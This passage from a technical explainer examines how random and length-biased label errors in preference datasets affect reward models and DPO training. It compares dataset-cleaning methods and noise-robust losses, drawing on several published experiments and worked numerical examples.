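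Wang, Liu and colleagues flipped labels for two newer models, again in dialogue and summary data. GPT-5 judged how often each trained model beat its version from before preference training. For the reward model columns, that earlier version wrote 20 responses, the reward model picked one, and GPT-5 compared it with the earlier version's default response. All figures are win rates in percent.

| Model and data | DPO, no added flips | DPO, 20% | DPO, 40% | Reward model, no added flips | Reward model, 20% | Reward model, 40% |
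|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HH-RLHF | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, HH-RLHF | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, summaries | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |

In all eight cases, raising the share of flipped labels from 20% to 40% reduced performance more than raising it from zero to 20%, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' curve. In one case the final win rate was 43.9%, so letting the reward model choose was worse than taking the default response. These models are larger than Gao and colleagues' but still small. Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter models, but without adding flips.

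The original labels already contain errors, so the true noise rates are higher than the column headings suggest. If a share *e*₀ of labels is wrong before the experiment and the researchers flip a share *f* at random, the total noise *e* follows from:

$$1-2e = (1-2e_0)(1-2f)$$

With 15% of labels already wrong, adding 20% flips gives a total of 29%, and adding 40% gives 43%.

Papers also mean different things by "noise". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2 with some or all of the labels replaced by random ones. The model scored 80.4% on RewardBench when 25% of the labels were random and 53.2% when all of them were. For a two-way choice, a random label is right half the time, so randomizing 25% of the labels is equivalent to flipping only 12.5% of them.

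*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels disagreed with the true scores. The scaling trend found with noise-free labels still held, with a slightly looser fit. The experiment drew its labels from the Bradley-Terry model, in which people often disagree about pairs with similar scores. A reward model can learn the right scores from this kind of disagreement, but additional flipped labels distort the scores it learns.

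### Robust by one measure, sensitive by another

Shen and colleagues found reward models robust to label noise, while Gao and colleagues found language models highly sensitive to it. The findings differ partly because the two groups measured different things and partly because they emphasised different noise levels. Shen and colleagues' main result is with 30% of the labels flipped, while Gao and colleagues' largest losses came above 40%.

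Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu applied both measures to the same training runs in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, three times at each noise level. Accuracy is the share of unflipped test labels that the model's own scores predict. The win rate compares the model's responses with those of models trained on unflipped labels, so 50% means the responses are equally good.

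| Labels flipped | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 65.5% | 45.9% |
| 20% | 64.8% | 41.7% |
| 30% | 65.3% | 34.5% |

With 30% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but the win rate fell by 15.5 points. Using either metric alone would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model is robust to wrong labels.

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response it scores higher, and random label flips leave that order mostly intact. The language model's outputs also depend on how large the score differences are. Flipped labels partly cancel correct ones, which shrinks those differences, so training probably changes the language model less.

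Another result from Luo and colleagues fits this explanation. A model trained on unflipped labels for one pass through the data instead of two had an accuracy of 64.7% but a win rate of only 37.8%. Stopping early therefore had much the same effect as flipping 20–30% of the labels. Luo and colleagues didn't test whether training longer would undo the effect of the flips.

Gao and colleagues compared each model with its own starting point, so a win rate above 50% meant that training had improved the model. Luo and colleagues compared their model with another that was fully trained, so its win rate of 34.5% doesn't mean that training made it worse. The judge was also a reward model, and people might see a smaller or larger difference.

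### Errors that favour one feature

Gao and colleagues found that the three kinds of noise did similar harm, and concluded that the rate of noise matters more than its type. But none of the three is biased towards a particular feature of the text, such as length.

Suppose the longer response is better in 75% of pairs, and annotators label all of those pairs correctly. In the other 25%, the shorter response is better, but annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. Then 15% of all labels are wrong (0.25 × 0.6). The table compares this dataset with one in which 15% of labels are flipped at random.

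| | Random errors | Errors that favour length |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels overall | 15% | 15% |
| Labels for the better response when it is longer | 85% | 100% |
| Labels for the better response when it is shorter | 85% | 40% |
| Learned score difference when it is shorter | +1.73 | −0.41 |
| Wrong labels after a majority vote of three | 6% | 16% |

The flip formula still holds within each group. Among pairs where the shorter response is better, *e* is 0.6, so the factor 1 − 2*e* is negative and the preference reverses. An overall noise rate hides this reversal because it averages this group with the less noisy one.

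The usual remedies for random errors, more data and more annotators, make this problem worse. In 400 such pairs, the longer response wins about 60% of the time, give or take 5 points. In 40,000 pairs, the margin shrinks to half a point, and the reward model can learn the wrong preference more precisely. Taking the majority vote of three annotators raises the error rate within this group from 60% to 65%.

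If the same annotators also label the test pairs, a model that always picks the longer response will match 90% of their labels, while a model that always picks the better response will match only 85%. The developer might then choose the biased model because it scores higher.

Several experiments confirm that label errors tied to a feature can change what a model prefers, unlike random errors. In simulations with a known true preference, Luo and colleagues flipped labels more often when an irrelevant feature was high. They measured the angle between the learned preference and the true one, where 0° would be perfect. The angle was about 9° with correct labels, 16° with 10% of labels flipped, 37° with 30% and 58° with 40%. At 40%, none of the noise-resistant methods they tried could recover the true preference. This happened only when the features had a skewed distribution. With symmetric features,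 the flips behaved like random ones, so errors tied to a feature don't always change what a model prefers.

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) made the same comparison with HH-RLHF and a 2.8-billion-parameter model. They flipped labels either at random or so that shorter responses tended to win. Once at least 20% of labels had been flipped according to length, a training loss designed to resist noise did worse than ordinary DPO. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also made flips depend on features such as length, and reports that ordinary DPO rapidly lost accuracy and output quality, whereas accuracy barely changed in Luo and colleagues' test with random flips.

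### Testing a dataset

A developer can run these experiments on the dataset they are considering:

1. Have several people label a few hundred test pairs according to the written standard, and don't flip these labels. Sort the pairs into groups, such as those in which the shorter response is better or a refusal is correct.
2. Train on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the dataset, sampling by prompt. If accuracy is still rising at the end, the dataset has few labels to spare.
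3. Flip 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the training labels at random, and train at least three times at each level.
4. Repeat with flips that all favour one feature, for example by reversing only labels that chose the shorter response.
5. For every run, record accuracy in each group, calibration error, the average reward gap, and how the final language model's responses compare with those of a model trained on the original labels. The judge should not be the model that produced the labels.

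The fourth step shows how many biased labels it would take to reverse one of the model's preferences. If reversing another 5% of labels is enough to make the model prefer padded answers, the original labels were already close to producing that preference. Each group must contain enough pairs for its accuracy to be informative, since 100 pairs leave a margin of error of up to 10 points.

The experiments are practical with a small model. A run by Luo and colleagues took 3 to 5.5 hours on a single consumer graphics card, so five noise levels with three runs each would take roughly two to three and a half days. A larger model may tolerate noise differently, so it is worth repeating at least the unflipped run and one flipped run at the intended size.

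### Choosing an outside benchmark

An outside benchmark helps because its labels don't share the dataset's biases, but RewardBench is no longer a good choice. Top scores on it are nearly perfect, and some of its items reward a particular layout or GPT-4's own preferences. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used JudgeBench and RM-Bench instead. JudgeBench tests whether a model can identify correct answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. RM-Bench includes conversations in which one model wrote a good response and the benchmark's makers inserted an error, sometimes by changing a single word. It also includes longer and more heavily formatted versions of the responses, which test directly for errors like those in the length example.

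Wang and colleagues' reward model trained on English data preferred a short correct response to a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time. When the incorrect response was longer, this fell to 59.8%. Their multilingual model dropped only from 84.7% to 78.3%. On easy items, where style favours the correct response, the English model did better (92.1% against 86.5%), so a benchmark made up of such items would have wrongly ranked it above the multilingual model.

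RewardBench 2 better predicts how useful a reward model will be, but only for some uses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from several other benchmarks. The quality of their picks correlated with their RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train language models with PPO. Very low scores predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, provided their base model and training prompts suited the language model. RewardBench 2 also includes questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, to check that a reward model doesn't strongly prefer one right answer to another.

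Part of the difficulty is that accuracy counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings are harmless or even helpful to reinforcement learning, and weights mistakes by their likely harm. The weighted scores usually predicted the final language model's performance better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

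Benchmarks can also miss a serious failure. *R-Align* (2026) compares two AI judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Each judge supplied the rewards for training a language model, and the rewards rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

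## Removing, correcting or down-weighting bad comparisons

The main options for handling suspect comparisons rest on different assumptions about what went wrong.

| Treatment | When it works |
|---|---|
| Relabel by hand | People can tell which response is better by the written standard |
| Remove the pair | Other pairs teach whatever this one would have taught |
| Flip the label | One response is clearly better, and the label points to the other |
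| Soften the label | The developer can estimate how likely the label is to be wrong |
| Change the training loss | Errors are random and the developer roughly knows their rate, or the model can recognise wrong labels as it trains |

Flipping the label would fix the dog pair. It wouldn't fix the detective pair, because both responses help frame someone and the model would still learn to prefer a harmful one.

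### Why a wrong flip costs more than a wrong removal

Suppose a partly trained reward model already gives the better response an 80% chance of winning. The table shows how strongly each treatment pushes the scores in the right direction (positive) or the wrong one (negative).

| Treatment | If the label was right | If the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Remove | 0 | 0 |
| Flip | −0.8 | +0.2 |

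Removing a correct label loses a push of 0.2, while flipping it loses 1.0. Removing a wrong label gains 0.8, while flipping it gains 1.0. Removal therefore gets most of the benefit of flipping when the label is wrong, and loses only a fifth as much when the label is correct.

On average, flipping flagged labels is better than removing them only if more than 80% are wrong, and keeping them is better than removing them only if fewer than 20% are. In the invented audit of HH-RLHF, 70% of the labels that conflicted with every model were wrong, as were 45% of those that conflicted with most models, so removal would be the better choice for both groups. These thresholds depend on what the model being trained has already learned. If it still gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, flipping is better whenever most of the flagged labels are wrong.

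### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li tested these choices in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They cleaned four datasets with 13 methods, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to imitate the chosen responses, and then applied DPO. The methods fall into five groups:

- GPT-4o scores both responses, and the method removes or flips the pair if the rejected one scores higher.
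- Eight models trained on the dataset itself supply an average reward gap, and the method removes or flips the pairs with the lowest gaps.
- Six public reward models vote, and the method removes or flips pairs whose labels all six oppose, or more than half oppose.
- A tagging model describes each prompt, and the method keeps 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or diversity.
- IFD scores identify pairs to remove or flip, using either the chosen response alone or the difference between the two responses.

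A reward model from outside the committee then scored each trained model's responses. The table gives the average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Low reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
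| Low reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| All six oppose, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six oppose, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Most oppose, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most oppose, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Diverse prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| IFD, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
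| IFD difference, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| IFD difference, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removing the pairs that most of the committee opposed gave the highest score on all four datasets. Flipping the labels on those pairs raised the score on HH-RLHF, but halved it on PKU-SafeRLHF and lowered it on the other two. Yeh and Li argue that this is because flipping fixes only mislabelled pairs, while many suspect pairs have poor prompts or two bad responses.

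Wrong labels alone can't easily explain the PKU-SafeRLHF results, however. Removing only the pairs that all six models opposed also cut the score to 3.27, yet removing a larger set that included them raised it to 8.48. The table gives one score per setting, so some of the differences may come from unstable training.

Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to wrong labels. The two prompt methods kept 6,000 of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs without checking any labels, yet they achieved more than half of the best method's gain. Better prompts or shorter training could be responsible. A control that removed the same number of pairs at random would have helped to separate these effects, but Yeh and Li didn't include one.

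Yeh and Li attribute the committee's advantage over GPT-4o partly to pairs with two harmful responses. They argue that a single judge keeps about half of these pairs, whereas a committee's votes on them are mixed, which makes removal more likely. But removal requires at least four opposing votes out of six. If each model guessed independently, that would happen only 34% of the time, so the committee would keep more of these pairs than the single judge. A more likely reason for the advantage is that the models share some ability to recognise bad pairs.

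Developers also have to decide how much data to remove. Yeh and Li recommend 20–30%, but their own scores don't support a single figure. On UltraFeedback, removing the pairs with the lowest reward gaps gave a worse result than using the original data, at every share removed from 10% to 40%.

Removing pairs whose labels contradicted most models' rankings raised the score in 26 of 28 tests with seven other training algorithms. In the worse of the two exceptions, it lowered the HelpSteer2 score from 6.92 to 4.31. With four other base models, removing such pairs always helped on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but helped in only three of eight tests on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Cleaning therefore seems most useful for datasets with many bad pairs and may not improve a carefully made one.

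### Can reward models judge their own cleaning?

The committee removes pairs that conflict with its preferences, so a model trained on the remaining pairs will probably write responses that similar reward models score highly. A higher reward could therefore reflect shared preferences instead of better responses. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two more reward models and got a similar ranking. But one of them, QRM, is closely related to a model in the committee, and all three scoring models were built on versions of Llama 3.

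GPT-4o's comparisons are more independent evidence. On 200 prompts per dataset, the model trained on the majority-filtered data had a win-or-tie rate of 65–77% against the one trained on the original data. Two equally good models would have a rate of 67% if a third of their comparisons were ties, and Yeh and Li don't report ties separately. Flipping the same pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF gave a win-or-tie rate of 55%, even though the average reward had halved.

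People judged only 50 of the HH-RLHF comparisons, to check whether GPT-4o's verdicts matched theirs. A stronger test of cleaning would have people compare responses from models trained on the cleaned data, the original data, and data with the same number of pairs removed at random, without knowing which model wrote each one.

### Matching the treatment to the cause

In their earlier audit of HH-RLHF, Yeh and colleagues developed a rule called Source-Aware Cleaning. It flips labels that all eight of their reward models oppose, since many of these are plain mistakes. It removes harmlessness pairs whose labels only one to three of the models support, since both responses are often bad. It keeps everything else, including helpfulness pairs on which people may have different tastes. Based on the published group sizes, the rule flips about 7% of the labels and removes about 8% of the pairs.

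The resulting dataset is HH-Clean. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on it with DPO won or tied 77% of 100 comparisons with a model trained on the original data, according to GPT-4o. With three other training algorithms, the rate was 71–73%. Simpler rules did about as well by average reward:

| Treatment of HH-RLHF | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 5.30 |
| Remove labels with no votes | 5.49 |
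| Flip labels with no votes | 6.00 |
| Remove labels with 0–3 votes | 7.14 |
| Source-Aware Cleaning | 7.32 |
| Flip labels with 0–3 votes | 7.40 |

Most of the gain came from treating the labels that had one to three votes. Flipping all of these labels did slightly better than the targeted rule, so the results give no clear reason to prefer that rule. Flipping may also do better with a reward model because it makes the labels agree more with other reward models.

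Differences of this size may not be meaningful. The model trained on the original data scored 5.30 here and 6.00 in PrefCleanBench, although both studies used the same dataset, base model, training algorithm and scoring model. One known difference is the DPO batch size.

Yeh and colleagues also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but they measured each model on its own dataset's test labels. If cleaning removed or reversed the test labels that were hard for reward models to predict, accuracy would rise even if the trained model were no better.

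### Losses that assume a flip rate

Instead of editing the dataset, a developer can change the loss to allow for wrong labels. Let *L* be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair, *L*′ the loss with the label reversed, and *e* the assumed share of flipped labels. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare an existing method, conservative DPO, with their own robust DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}} = (1-e)L + eL' \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)L - eL'}{1-2e}$$

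Conservative DPO gives every label the same softening. With *e* at 0.1, it treats each chosen response as having a 90% chance of being the better one. Robust DPO subtracts the reversed loss, which cancels the effect of flips on average. A correct label survives with probability 1 − *e* and flips with probability *e*, so the expected numerator is:

$$(1-e)\big[(1-e)L - eL'\big] + e\big[(1-e)L' - eL\big] = (1-2e)L$$

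Dividing by 1 − 2*e* leaves *L*, the loss that the correct label would have given.

If 80% of careful annotators prefer the short answer to the egg question, and accidents flip 20% of the labels, then 68% of recorded labels favour the short answer. The correct reward gap is 1.39. The table shows how each loss, with *e* set to 0.2, would push a gap that is already correct.

| Loss | Push from a label for the short answer | Push from a label for the long answer | Average push |
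|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | +0.20 | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| Conservative DPO | 0 | −0.60 | −0.19 |
| Robust DPO | +0.53 | −1.13 | 0 |

When labels are randomly flipped, ordinary DPO learns too small a gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and conservative DPO shrinks it further. Of the three methods, only robust DPO corrects for this bias. But it also makes the largest update on every label, right or wrong, so it needs enough similar pairs for the errors to cancel, and it doesn't recover the information lost to the flips.

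In practice, nobody knows *e* exactly. The next table shows the preference for the short answer that a model trained with each loss would eventually learn under different assumed values of *e*. The correct preference is 80%, and the true flip rate is still 20%.

| Assumed *e* | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 68% |
| 10% | 64% | 73% |
| 20% | 61% | 80% |
| 30% | 57% | 95% |
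| 40% | 54% | Grows towards 100% |

An underestimate leaves robust DPO partly corrected. An overestimate makes it exaggerate the majority's preference until it treats the minority's choices as mistakes.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, using GPT-2 large. A sentiment model scored the reviews each trained model wrote. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO scored 0.99, as high as DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. On HH-RLHF, where the true flip rate is unknown, they tried values of *e* from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best accuracy with 0.1. They measured accuracy on HH-RLHF's own test labels, which may contain the same kinds of error.

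### Letting the model discount its own labels

Other losses use the model's own predictions to decide which labels to trust. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose distributionally robust DPO. With Δ for the reward gap and β′ for a setting that controls how strongly the loss discounts unlikely labels, it is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\Delta)^{1/\beta'}\right]$$

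With β′ at its default of 1, each pair's weight is proportional to the probability the model gives its label, so a label given 80% gets four times the weight of one given 20%. This offsets the usual tendency of surprising labels to change the model more. The method's name is slightly misleading, because distributionally robust training usually gives *more* weight to examples with large losses.

The method doesn't require a flip rate, but it can erase a minority preference. For the egg question, each label would affect the model equally strongly whichever answer it favored, so training would keep moving the model toward the 68% majority's choice until it always preferred the short answer.

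Wu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 55.2% for ordinary DPO and 57.1% for robust DPO. The model's responses beat the dataset's chosen responses 61.7% of the time with these flips and 56.7% of the time without added flips. Noise is unlikely to have improved the model, so these win rates probably include a lot of random variation.

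In July 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues published an "unbiased" version of DPO. Its loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}$$

Here *a* is the assumed flip rate divided by one minus that rate, and *e* is the mathematical constant, not the flip rate. Apart from a constant, this is the same loss that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues wrote down in 2024 and set aside as biased. The two groups use "biased" differently. The average loss differs from the one correct labels would give, but training can still reach the correct scores. For the egg question, the model would learn the correct 80% if the assumed flip rate were right.

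The advantage of this loss over robust DPO is that a label has less influence when the model strongly favors the other response, so one mistake does less harm. Wang, Liu and colleagues also argue that overestimating the flip rate is safe, but their proof assumes that one response in each pair is always better, with no honest disagreement. When people genuinely split 80 to 20, this loss has the same targets as robust DPO, so assuming a flip rate of 30% gives a preference of 95%.

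The table compares win rates, again judged by GPT-5. The first two columns average the results of the earlier dialogue and summary tests over all three flip rates. The last two use UltraFeedback without added flips.

| Loss | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.4 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 56.3 |
| Conservative DPO | 70.7 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 55.1 |
| IPO | 81.8 | 72.0 | 72.7 | 57.8 |
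| Robust DPO | 84.7 | 74.5 | 72.1 | 58.3 |
| Distributionally robust DPO | 85.3 | 76.6 | 65.8 | 56.5 |
| Unbiased DPO | 85.9 | 79.4 | 74.3 | 60.6 |

The unbiased loss had the best result in every column, though its lead over the next best was small. IPO, which trains toward a fixed reward gap and does not identify flipped labels, produced much of the same improvement. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from keeping the model from being overconfident, whether or not the labels are wrong.

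In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (July 2026) train a small second network to set each pair's weight from the language model's current scores for the two responses. Because they have no trusted labels to train this network on, they translate prompts into Chinese and back, and adjust the weights so that the language model prefers the same response after the rewording.

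They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. GPT-5.1 compared this model's responses to 800 prompts with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the same flipped labels.

| | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins / losses | 62% / 14% | 61% / 9% | 61% / 12% |
| Dialogue: wins / losses | 65% / 20% | 74% / 13% | 41% / 17% |
| Summaries: average weight of intact / flipped pairs | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.39 | 0.56 / 0.41 |
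| Dialogue: average weight of intact / flipped pairs | 0.54 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.40 | 0.52 / 0.50 |

When 40% of the dialogue labels were flipped, the network gave intact and flipped pairs almost the same weight, so its remaining advantage probably comes from something other than the weighting. In two of the six settings, weighting each pair by the model's predicted probability of its label worked slightly better. Consistency is also a weak substitute for trusted labels, because a model that always prefers the longer response stays consistent when the prompt changes.

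These experiments flipped labels at random, which suits methods that assume random errors. When errors favour one feature, such as length, no single flip rate describes the dataset, and noise-resistant losses can fail, as they did in the earlier tests by Luo and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues.

### What filtering takes out

Cleaning can turn a modest preference into a unanimous one. Suppose 60% of labels on some kind of question favour short answers, and a reward model flags the other 40%. If the developer removes or flips the flagged labels, all the labels left favour the short answer. The reward gap between short and long answers should have settled at 0.41, but now it will keep growing as long as training continues.

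Filtering with reward models also removes correct labels on hard pairs, where the models make more mistakes. Some of these labels could have corrected biases that reward models share, so filtering can make a dataset less useful even if it looks cleaner.

The removed pairs may come mostly from one language, one type of prompt or a few annotators, or most may share one feature. A developer should check for each of these before training on the filtered data.

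### When to buy better labels

Suppose a developer has 1,000 flagged pairs, 70% of them with wrong labels. Flipping every label gives 700 correct labels and 300 wrong ones. If three people judge each pair and their majority is wrong 7% of the time, relabelling gives 930 correct and 70 wrong. The majority will probably be wrong more often than that, since flagged pairs tend to be difficult, but relabelling keeps examples that removal would lose.

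The time needed for relabelling depends heavily on the size of the dataset. About 11,400 HH-RLHF labels have no supporting votes. Relabelling them with three judgments per pair, at two minutes each, would take about 1,140 hours, whereas the PrefCleanBench committee scored the entire dataset in under six hours on four GPUs. HelpSteer2 has only 8,677 training pairs in PrefCleanBench. Relabelling a quarter of them at the same rate would take about 220 hours, and removing that many would leave noticeably less training data.

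Yeh and colleagues suggest asking annotators to recheck labels that contradict every reward model's ranking, and assigning extra annotators to pairs that the models rank differently. They also recommend a "both are bad" option, similar to the one in HelpSteer2-Preference.

Human labels are most valuable where reward models are likely to all make the same mistake, such as when judging answers that contradict a user's false belief. But if annotators disagree because the guidelines don't cover a case, the developer should decide on a rule for it before paying for more labels. Otherwise, the new annotators will probably disagree in the same way.
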